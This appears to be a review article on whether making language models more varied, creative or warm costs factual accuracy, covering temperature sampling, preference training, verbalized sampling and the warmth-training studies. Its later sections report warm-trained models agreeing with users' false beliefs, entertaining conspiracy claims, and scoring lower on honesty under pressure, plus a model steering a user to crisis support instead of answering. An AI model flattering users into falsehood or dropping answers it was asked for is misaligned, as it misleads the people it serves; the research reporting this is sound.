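Breadth in these proofs means coverage of valid strings, which is closer to diversity than to writing quality or warmth. But a model can have breadth without being diverse, and vice versa. Suppose a model opens 99.9% of its poems with "in twilight's hush" but gives every other valid poem a tiny probability. It has full breadth, though readers would find it repetitive. Another model might write a million excellent and very different poems but be unable to write any others. It has no breadth by the formal definition, though readers wouldn't notice the limit.

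A user who wants one good poem doesn't need a model that could write every possible poem. The theorems don't rule out a model that writes beautifully, varies its work and avoids false statements, as long as it leaves some valid sentences unwritten, as all human writers do.

Abstention affects the two lines of theory differently. A model that answers "I don't know" can avoid the once-only bound, because OpenAI's version counts that answer as valid. In the breadth results, abstaining avoids errors but doesn't increase coverage. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that only ever writes "I am a language model", which never hallucinates but has almost no breadth.

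The game also leaves out much of what developers control. As *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains, it focuses on what information a generator needs and sets aside statistical assumptions and implementation details. It therefore can't predict what a particular temperature or fine-tuning method will do.

### A fixed budget for accuracy and creativity

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, state the popular belief as an equation. If A is a model's accuracy, C its creativity and κ its total capacity, they write

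- A + α × C = κ

where α is a positive number that sets the weight of creativity. If κ stays fixed, an increase in C must reduce A by α times as much. With α at 0.5, for example, raising creativity by 0.1 would cost 0.05 in accuracy.

The subtraction is correct, but it gives a trade-off because Mohsin and colleagues assume a fixed budget. They write that a "natural framework posits" this budget, but they don't derive it from their theorems about hallucination, and they don't estimate α or κ for any real model.

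Even if capacity limits both abilities, the limit would normally be A + α × C ≤ κ, so a model below it could improve in both at once. An equals sign would be correct only if every model already used its whole capacity as well as possible.

Comparisons between models can't easily test the equation, because each model may have its own capacity, κ. Claude Opus 4.1 writes better than GPT-5 and makes fewer errors, but the equation could still hold if Opus has a larger κ. If κ can take whatever value fits, no pair of models could contradict the equation. A proper test would hold capacity fixed by changing one model's settings or training, then measure both its creative writing and its factual accuracy. Mohsin and colleagues report that models tuned for factuality do worse on open-ended creative tasks, and that models tuned for storytelling make more factual errors. These results show that some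 kinds of training improve one ability and weaken the other, but they don't show that every kind must.

Mohsin and colleagues also argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Their proof lists all possible models and constructs a set of "right answers" that contradicts each model on at least one question. Answering "I don't know" also fails, because it differs from the constructed answer. This shows that no model can match every conceivable set of answers, but the constructed answers need not reflect the real world. OpenAI's hypothetical program with a database and a calculator would fail this test even though it would never tell a user anything false.

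Their own discussion of uncertainty weakens the case for a necessary trade-off. A model may be unsure of the next word because it lacks a fact, or because many continuations would be equally good. When the model lacks a fact, choosing less likely words leads to fabrication, but in creative writing it can produce variety "without sacrificing correctness". They point out that a fixed temperature treats both situations alike. A better method of choosing words could in principle solve this problem.

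Creativity requires a model to write things it has not seen, but those things need not be false. Improvisation therefore does not require hallucination, contrary to an argument that Mohsin and colleagues also discuss. The sum 4,817 + 2,306 = 7,123 may appear nowhere in a model's training text, and it is still correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator is a more general counterexample, since every string it produces is new to it and, after some finite point, every one is valid.

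## Temperature and preference training: how varied the output is

Changing the temperature directly tests claim (a), that adjusting one model's settings for more variety raises its errors. It affects how often the program picks unlikely tokens, but not what the model has learned.

### How temperature works

At each step, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, making p_i proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. In full:

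- p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are three candidate tokens, with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1, exp(3) is 20.1, exp(2) is 7.4 and exp(0) is 1. These add up to 28.5, so the top token's probability is 20.1/28.5, or about 0.71.

| Token's score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.08 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between token scores and a high one narrows them, but neither changes the tokens' order. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs take the highest-scoring token every time.

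Now suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and the model has learned to associate the country most strongly with Sydney. Sydney scores 3, Canberra 2 and Melbourne 0. At T = 1 the model answers correctly 26% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts this to 12%, and at T = 0 the answer is always Sydney. A low temperature makes the model give its highest-scoring answer more often, which removes errors only where that answer is right. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which covers hallucination in industrial settings, does not count temperature among its remedies.

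The effect on a whole test depends on the mix of questions. The next table gives the share of wrong answers on a hypothetical test that uses the same three scores as before. The true answer scores highest on half of the questions, and a false one scores highest on the other half.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer on top | 0% | 12% | 29% | 39% |
| False answer on top | 100% | 88% | 74% | 69% |
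| Average | 50% | 50% | 52% | 54% |

The two halves nearly cancel out. Errors would rise more clearly with temperature in a model whose most probable answer is usually right, and would fall in one whose most probable answer is usually wrong.

Long texts are more sensitive to temperature than one-word answers because they involve many draws. If the third token in the example is nonsense, its 0.2% probability at T = 0.5 gives a 20% chance of at least one bad token in 100 draws. At T = 1, its probability is 3.5% and the chance rises to 97%. Many programs therefore discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to p.

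### Shakespearean Sparks: errors and correct variety rise together

In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) report that hallucination and creativity both increase with temperature. They tested four of Meta's open Llama models, with about 1, 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, on 600 questions from TriviaQA and 256 from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. Every question had at least three accepted answers.

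A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the program normally takes its token scores from the last one. He and colleagues also stopped the process at earlier layers and took answers from there. At each layer, the model answered every question 50 times, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. They then calculated two measures:

- Hallucination = wrong answers / all answers
- Creativity = number of distinct correct answers

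An answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer. A program counts the distinct correct answers by grouping those with similar meanings. If 20 of the 50 answers are wrong and the other 30 fall into four groups, the hallucination score is 0.4 and the creativity score is 4.

When He and colleagues raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.6 to 1.0 on TriviaQA, both measures rose across its layers. They conclude that "creativity comes with hallucination".

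The temperature formula predicts this result. Suppose that the tokens with scores of 3 and 2 both lead to correct answers and the third leads to a wrong one. Raising T from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the probability of the less likely correct answer from 12% to 31%, and that of the wrong answer from 0.2% to 8%. A higher temperature spreads probability over true and false alternatives alike. Wrong answers add nothing to the creativity score, and each one uses up one of the 50 chances to find another correct answer. The experiment shows two effects of temperature, but no evidence that errors make a model more creative.

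He and colleagues combined the two measures, with equal weight, to find the layer with the best balance. They recommend layer 4 for the smallest and largest models and layer 8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Layer 30 scored best in the 8-billion-parameter model, but they suggest using a much earlier one to save computing time. If the last layer isn't always the best source of varied correct answers, the amount of error that accompanies a given amount of variety can differ between layers of the same model.

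Their claim that larger models are both more creative and more prone to hallucination is weaker. The largest of the four models, Llama 2 13B, belongs to the oldest generation, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, belongs to the newest. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models share a generation, so the comparison mixes the effects of size with those of changes in training. On AA-Omniscience, larger open models generally answer more questions correctly. He and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a subset of models and name bigger ones they would like to add.

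Their definition of creativity also has little to do with writing. A model that lists four moons of Jupiter scores higher than one that always names Europa, though neither has written anything original. In TriviaQA, the accepted answers are often alternative names for the same thing, so some of the variety may just be in the wording. He and colleagues call the definition narrow and say it doesn't fully capture novelty and originality in open-ended tasks. Their measure is closest to diversity, restricted to questions with an answer key.

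### Newer tests find little effect on errors

Later experiments have used newer models and a wider range of tasks, mostly at temperatures from 0 to 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) has the cleanest experiment. It tested four recent open models from Alibaba, Google and OpenAI on 1,094 questions about little-known facts, at T = 0 and T = 1, with all other settings the same. The share of questions on which a model recalled the complete answer changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

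The effect is also small when the model has a document to work from. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures from 0 to 1 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, and a higher temperature did better in the rest. A model's accuracy typically varied by about two percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models.

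*HalluHard* likewise found a negligible effect of temperature in its longer conversations. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), which had a small OpenAI model rewrite personal documents, the average number of detected errors fell from 2.48 at T = 0 to 1.80 at T = 1, but the counts varied so much between documents that the drop may be due to chance.

*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear exception. Most models' scores for agreement with the reference answers stayed within 0.02 across temperatures, but those of Falcon-7B, an older and smaller model, dropped from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1 on one set of questions. Weaker models may spread probability more evenly across possible next tokens, which would make them more likely to sample a wrong one. That could also explain why He and colleagues saw a rise in models from 2023 and 2024, though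 some of those models' answers came from intermediate layers.

On this evidence, claim (a) is true of some models but largely false of recent ones within the usual range of temperatures. It could still hold at temperatures well above 1, where text starts to become incoherent.

### Temperature and the novelty of stories

Raising the temperature may add little creativity, even if it barely reduces accuracy. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) prompted the largest Llama 2 chat model to "Write a story" at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. They used top-k sampling with k = 50 to keep the text readable. They compared the results with the model's most likely story, generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

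Thirty-six people, most with little writing experience, each rated five of 31 stories on a five-point scale. They judged how new and how typical each story was compared with the most likely story, and how well it held together. Novelty rose with temperature, but only by an estimated 0.31 points per unit, or about 0.6 points over the whole range from 0 to 2. Stories also became harder to follow, by about half a point over the same range. The raters saw no reliable change in how typical the stories were or how well their sentences connected.

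A separate analysis of 100 stories per temperature supports the same conclusion. Stories generated at high temperatures covered much the same range of meanings as those generated at lower ones, although a small sample was more likely to include an unusual story at high temperatures. Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that temperature mostly changes the odds of finding variety that the model could already produce.

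The study covers one prompt and one model, which is now three years old, and its raters agreed only moderately with each other. It also measured incoherence, such as a story that becomes hard to follow, rather than hallucination, such as a false date in an essay.

Many users of current models can't change the temperature. *HalluHard* (February 2026) reports that OpenAI offered no temperature setting for the GPT models in the study, including GPT-5. Google strongly recommended leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 still accepted a temperature when Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tested it for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), although Anthropic advised against setting temperature and top-p together. People who run an open model on their own machines can choose any value.

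### Why preference training narrows the output

Temperature can only redistribute the probability that training has assigned. If a model gives one joke a probability of 99% and another 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves the first joke at 91%. Much of this concentration comes from the training that follows pretraining.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it partly to the people whose ratings guide preference training. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this habit into their judgements, a model trained on those judgements will learn to produce typical text. Zhang and colleagues call the habit typicality bias and write the reward that training aims for as

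- reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the original model) + noise

The original model's probability of producing a particular response roughly measures how typical that response is. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good responses.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one original model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

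A small preference can have a large effect because training amplifies it. Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. Among responses of equal true quality, the ideal result of such training is

- new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

This has the same form as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If β equals α, then γ is 2, and three equally good jokes with scores of 3, 2 and 0 get the probabilities in the T = 0.5 column above. If β is a quarter of α, then γ is 5 and the top joke's share rises from 71% to over 99%.

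Raising the temperature to restore variety also weakens the preference for good responses over bad ones that the same training instilled. This may be why high settings make the output incoherent before they make it much more novel. The formula is only a loose guide to the effect of temperature, because it concerns whole responses and temperature acts on one token at a time.

Raters are probably not the only reason output becomes less varied. Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety the most. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the reduction occurs in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and a common form of preference training reduced it. The stage responsible may differ between models, since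 each developer trains its models differently.

Stories give one example of this result. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and 88.3% of them contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions uncommon in published English fiction. Stories about a man called Elias in a lighthouse occur in training data, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites 3,053 stories in one open model's data as the source of the pattern. But they are too rare there to explain how often models write them. Amplification of the kind the formula describes could explain the difference, by turning a slight lead into near-total dominance.

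### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured sameness on a larger scale. They selected 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had each of 25 models respond to every request 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. As in CREATE, a program then compared the responses by meaning. A similarity of 1 means two responses are essentially the same.

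In 79% of model-request combinations, the model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. A user who consults several chatbots for more varied ideas may therefore get less variety than expected.

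The researchers also raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one. Even then, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer and colleagues question how to interpret these numbers. Random pairs of responses to different requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary, so their similarity will be higher. When the researchers compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, which still indicates some convergence, but less than the original comparison suggests.

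Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which responses to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In that paper's data, 90% of the responses used the river, 3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. The responses are still heavily concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three requests but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a reliable human comparison, neither study can show how much narrower the models' range is than people's.

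The rarer images show that the models can produce alternatives, which matters for the remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking 15 models for metaphors. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. With these two prompts, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the model used to label the responses failed to classify far more of them, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably. The researchers also did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

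### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of a single response. Even a model that has collapsed onto its most typical response then gives a varied list, because that is the most typical response to this request. Asking for jokes with a probability below 0.1, for example, makes the list more unusual. The method needs no access to the model's settings, so it works with models whose temperature is fixed.

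In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Average quality, as scored by a model judge, changed little, although the basic version of the method lowered the score for stories from 59.3 to 56.5 out of 100.

The researchers also checked the effect on factual answers, which makes their study unusually useful for assessing the supposed trade-off. One test asked questions with at least 20 correct answers, such as naming a US state, and another used 300 questions from the original SimpleQA. The next table gives averages across models, with human ratings of diversity at the bottom. "List" means asking for several answers without probabilities.

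| | Direct request | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible correct answers that the model named | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Share of its answers that were correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| First or likeliest answer correct, SimpleQA | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Diversity of poems (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Diversity of stories (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Diversity of jokes (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

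When prompted directly for a state, Claude 4 Sonnet generated "California" 95 times out of 100 and only two different states in all. With verbalized sampling, it generated "California" five times and 20 different states in all.

With greater coverage, the error rate rose from almost zero to about four in every 100 answers. Under the breadth theorems, even one invalid answer is a failure, regardless of how many there are, but this increase is small next to the nearly sevenfold increase in coverage. By the definition in *Shakespearean Sparks*, the models became far more creative and hallucinated slightly more.

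Average accuracy on SimpleQA did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 18% to 25% and Qwen3 fell from 42% to 38%, though with 300 questions some of that change is noise. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so the models may have changed how often they guess without the test showing it.

The probabilities in verbalized sampling may matter less than its name suggests. For jokes, asking for a plain list produced most of the gain in human ratings. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. A model writing a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which it cannot do when it answers the same request in 50 separate conversations. In the human ratings, the probabilities helped poems and stories more than jokes, so a plain list may not be enough for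 longer writing.

### Did the narrowing bring fewer errors?

The HelpSteer result is evidence that variety and accuracy are not opposites. Raters preferred typical responses even when the alternatives were equally correct, so training on this preference narrows a model's output without making it more truthful.

A bias towards typical text could even add errors, because it favors a popular misconception when that misconception is more common in the training text than the truth, just as a low temperature favors Sydney over Canberra. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study in which trained models gave answers that all had the same meaning to between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The models were consistent on those questions, but not necessarily correct.

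Preference training can still reduce errors in another way, because the model learns to give more correct answers if raters reward them. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, that reward is part of the true-quality term, and the pull towards typical text is a separate term weighted by α. Reducing α to zero would remove that pull and keep the reward for correct answers.

The formula is a simplification, and a direct test would measure one model's diversity and errors before and after preference training. The studies here measured them separately or changed only the prompt. Still, the prompt changes show that a trained model can recover much of its lost variety with little or no loss of accuracy. How varied a model's answers are therefore doesn't determine how accurate they are. Repetitive answers can all be right, as when a model names California 95 times out of 100, or all wrong, as when it always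 gives Sydney as Australia's capital.

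## Training a model to sound warm

Making a model's answers warmer may reduce accuracy more than making them more varied, which seems to reduce it only a little. The best-known evidence for claim (b), that training a model to be more expressive increases its errors, is a study by Ibrahim and colleagues published in Nature in April 2026. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in October 2026, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, that much of the increase comes from the training itself rather than the warmth.

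### Five models trained on friendlier replies

Ibrahim and colleagues began with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They picked 1,617, spread evenly over factual questions, creative requests, technical problems, advice, refusals and everything else. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound as if they came from a close and supportive friend, while keeping every fact. To check the rewrites, they compared 50 with the originals.

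They fine-tuned five models on these replies: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used a small, older model to calculate how much more likely each reply was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

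Each original model and its warm version answered questions from four tests in their own words:

- TriviaQA, on general knowledge (500 questions)
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions (500)
- MedQA, medical exam questions reworded as if the user were asking about a relative (500)
- MASK Disinformation, on conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods (125)

Training the models to sound warm raised their error rates, as judged by GPT-4o, by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA. The estimated average effect was 7.43 points, a relative increase of about 60% over the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%.

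The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no clear difference, but the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for it. When the user stated a wrong belief about the answer, the gap was 11 points.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

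The study's summary reports a larger increase in error rates, of 10 to 30 percentage points. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, repeats that range as the general result, although the average increase was 7.43 points.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the results for each model. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training, averaged over the four tests. The last row is a simple average of the rows above.

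| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a wrong belief | Sad, with a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

Only Mistral Small lost more than 10 points on plain questions. The top of the headline range fits Qwen's result with users who were both sad and wrong. GPT-4o lost less than 7 points in every column, so the headline range describes the worse cases rather than what a typical user of a typical warm model would see.

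Sadness also affected the models differently, greatly widening the gap for Qwen and both Llamas but narrowing it for GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

The table's averages differ slightly from the published estimates of 7.43 and 11.9, which come from a regression. The gap is larger for wrong beliefs (11 points published, 8.6 in the table) because the published figure also covers messages that combined the belief with an emotion, a remark about the relationship or a statement of what was at stake.

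### Agreeing with an error and making one

A warm model can give a wrong answer because the user suggested it, or it can make the mistake on its own. In both cases the user reads a false statement presented as fact, but only the first is sycophantic. A developer would need different remedies for the two problems.

The Nature study can separate them because every model answered each question with and without a wrong belief attached. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. Subtracting one error rate from the other cancels out the errors a model makes either way and leaves the effect of the user's belief.

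In the preprint's figures for messages without other personal remarks, a wrong belief lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in the original models and 6.7 points in the warm models. The increase is just over a third, close to the 40% that Ibrahim and colleagues report for sycophancy overall. It came from Llama 8B, GPT-4o and Qwen. Warmth training did not make Llama 70B or Mistral Small more sensitive to a wrong belief, at least in these messages.

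So greater sycophancy explains only about 1.8 of the 8.6 points that warm models lost when users stated a wrong belief. They lost the other 6.8 points even when users suggested nothing.

Two of the tests make this distinction hard to draw because their questions often contain the false idea. When the researchers asked the warm Mistral Small whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, its reply invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many believe he did escape. That reply may be going along with the question's suggestion. TriviaQA questions seldom suggest a wrong answer, so the 4.9-point rise there is probably the best measure of plain hallucination.

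Another possible explanation, that the warm models abstained less, accounts for little of the overall increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals and admissions of ignorance out of the error rates, except on the disinformation questions, where a refusal counted as correct. Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts before warmth training and 50 afterwards. Even if it got all the additional questions wrong, that would add only about four points to its error rate on that test. On TriviaQA, all five warm models declined slightly more often than the originals.

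### Four checks on the result

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems. The exception was Llama 8B, which dropped from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Most of the warm models evidently kept their knowledge but used it less well in open conversation.

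Reply length explained little of the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, against 877), and longer replies contained slightly fewer errors, but after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

The most informative check was to train Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations in a cold style. In the preprint, Qwen did 1.2 points worse on plain questions after cold training and 9.7 points worse after warm training. Llama 70B did 7.1 points better after cold training and 4.8 points worse after warm training. In the Nature version, the cold models had lower error rates than the warm ones across all conditions, and 79% of the differences were statistically significant.

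The cold replies are not a neutral baseline, though, because GPT-4o produced them by stripping the warm replies down to concise, direct information. Practice at writing such replies might itself improve test scores, as Llama 70B's gain suggests. The comparison therefore shows how the effects of warm training differ from those of cold training, but not from those of training on ordinary replies. For GPT-4o, the researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version, so each training step changed the model less.

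Finally, they left the models unchanged and told them to be warm in a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Qwen lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama 70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions and barely changed when the user stated a wrong belief. The system prompt therefore had less consistent effects than training the models to be warm.

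Lujain Ibrahim, the lead author, said in PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate*, "I don't think the takeaway is 'warmth is bad'". The Nature paper suggests that models learn the conflict between warmth and accuracy from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship, and from raters who reward kindness over correctness. If so, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, might help, though the researchers did not test this.

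### What training does without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues added the control that the Nature study lacked. They built a larger version of its dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and made three variants. One kept ChatGPT's original replies, one used warm rewrites, and one matched the tone to the type of request. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each: the same Llama 8B as in the Nature study, Alibaba's Qwen3, and a version of Qwen3 that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

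The next table shows score changes relative to the untrained models. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a change of −0.14 is a loss of 14 percentage points. "Neutral" means training on the original replies.

| Test | Llama, neutral | Llama, warm | Qwen3, neutral | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, neutral | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
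| MedQA | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| MASK honesty | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.11 |

Neutral training lowered Llama's score by 0.14 on GSM8K and 0.09 on TruthfulQA, and warm training did not lower either score by more. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, a difference between the training text and the test tasks. A model trained on long, rambling chats may get worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the chats.

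The TriviaQA results fit this account less well. Llama and Qwen3 each lost 0.04 more accuracy after warm training than after neutral training, but the DeepSeek model lost 0.09 less. The average loss across the three models was about 0.07 for both kinds of training. A difference of 0.04 is 20 questions out of 500, which could be chance.

The scoring may also count against warm models. Shi and colleagues scored TriviaQA answers by exact match, and they acknowledge that a paraphrase can be marked wrong even if it means almost the same as the accepted answer. The judge in the Nature study, by contrast, accepted a reply if any part of it contained the right answer.

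### Matching the training data to the tasks

If mismatched data caused the losses, better-matched data should prevent them. Shi and colleagues made a smaller set of 4,803 examples from sources related to the tests, including math, medical questions and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies that were all warm. In another set, the tone depended on the source: direct for math, firm for users' errors, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

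Most of the losses disappeared. After warm training on this set, Llama lost only 0.01 on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. The DeepSeek model's scores on those three tests did not change, and Qwen3 lost between 0.02 and 0.04.

This result shows that warm training can leave factual accuracy nearly intact, but not why. The new set was less than a third as large, so the models had less chance to forget what they knew. GPT-4o had also written the replies from scratch, and some examples came from the tests' own training portions. Practice can't explain the TriviaQA result, though, because none of the examples came from that test.

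Warm training on the matched data still lowered honesty scores on MASK, by 0.23 for Llama, 0.13 for the DeepSeek model and 0.09 for Qwen3. When the tone fit the task, scores fell less for Llama (0.08) and the DeepSeek model (0.06), and rose by 0.20 for Qwen3.

MASK measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states as true without that pressure, which is different from hallucination. One prompt demands a persuasive article "proving" that the Moon landing was a hoax. A model that complies may still answer correctly when asked directly whether the landing happened. The drop in score therefore suggests that warm training made models more compliant, which is closer to sycophancy than to a failure to recall facts. Even that is uncertain, because the warm versions of all three models scored higher than the neutral ones on the ShareGPT conversations.

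The experiment with matched data had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the drop in the MASK score came from the warm tone and how much from the new training itself.

### EmoFact: the same question from an upset user

The Nature study found its largest effects when users were sad. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EmoFact to test whether emotional wording disturbs factual answers. They took 1,664 questions from ten tests and added one sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each question. For example, one math problem about typing speed ends with a line about drowning in despair.

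On TriviaQA, emotional wording lowered the unmodified Llama's score by 0.04, the warm version's by 0.05 and the matched-tone version's by 0.03. The unmodified DeepSeek model's score also fell by 0.04, but the scores of its two retrained versions fell by only 0.01. Warm training on matched data therefore made Llama only slightly more sensitive to the user's feelings, and it made DeepSeek less sensitive.

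The unmodified Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 0.43 to 0.29, while the warm-trained version's fell only from 0.53 to 0.49. The unmodified model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering, which is unhelpful but not a hallucination.

The same ambiguity could affect the Nature study. Its judge had to mark every reply as correct or incorrect, so it might have marked a warm model's reply as incorrect when the model comforted a sad user without answering the question. Some of the 11.9 points could therefore come from missing answers rather than false ones.

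Shi and colleagues ran EmoFact only on the unmodified models and those trained on matched data, so it does not repeat the Nature experiment or show how the models trained on warm ShareGPT conversations would respond to a sad user.

### Which explanation fits better

Both studies find that fine-tuning can make a model less accurate, but they differ on how much the warm tone adds to this effect. Only the Nature study compares warm training with cold training, and only the reply compares it with neutral training.

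Shi and colleagues' explanation fits small models best. All the models they tested had about 8 billion parameters, and Llama 8B was the only model in Ibrahim and colleagues' Nature study whose general knowledge clearly declined. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of Llama 8B, so they can't rule out general damage to that model.

General forgetting explains the results less well for the larger models. Cold training on the same conversations left Qwen 32B almost unharmed and improved Llama 70B, so those conversations don't damage every model trained on them. The effect of sadness is also hard to attribute to general forgetting. When the user was sad, Qwen lost 20.8 points after warm training and 0.6 after cold training.

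Warmth also had less chance to do harm in the reply's tests. Models chose from given options on TruthfulQA and MedQA, and were told to answer GSM8K with only a number. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found little or no loss on a multiple-choice test for four of their five models. If warmth leads a model to soften or distort its answers in conversation, a test that allows only a letter or a number would probably not detect it.

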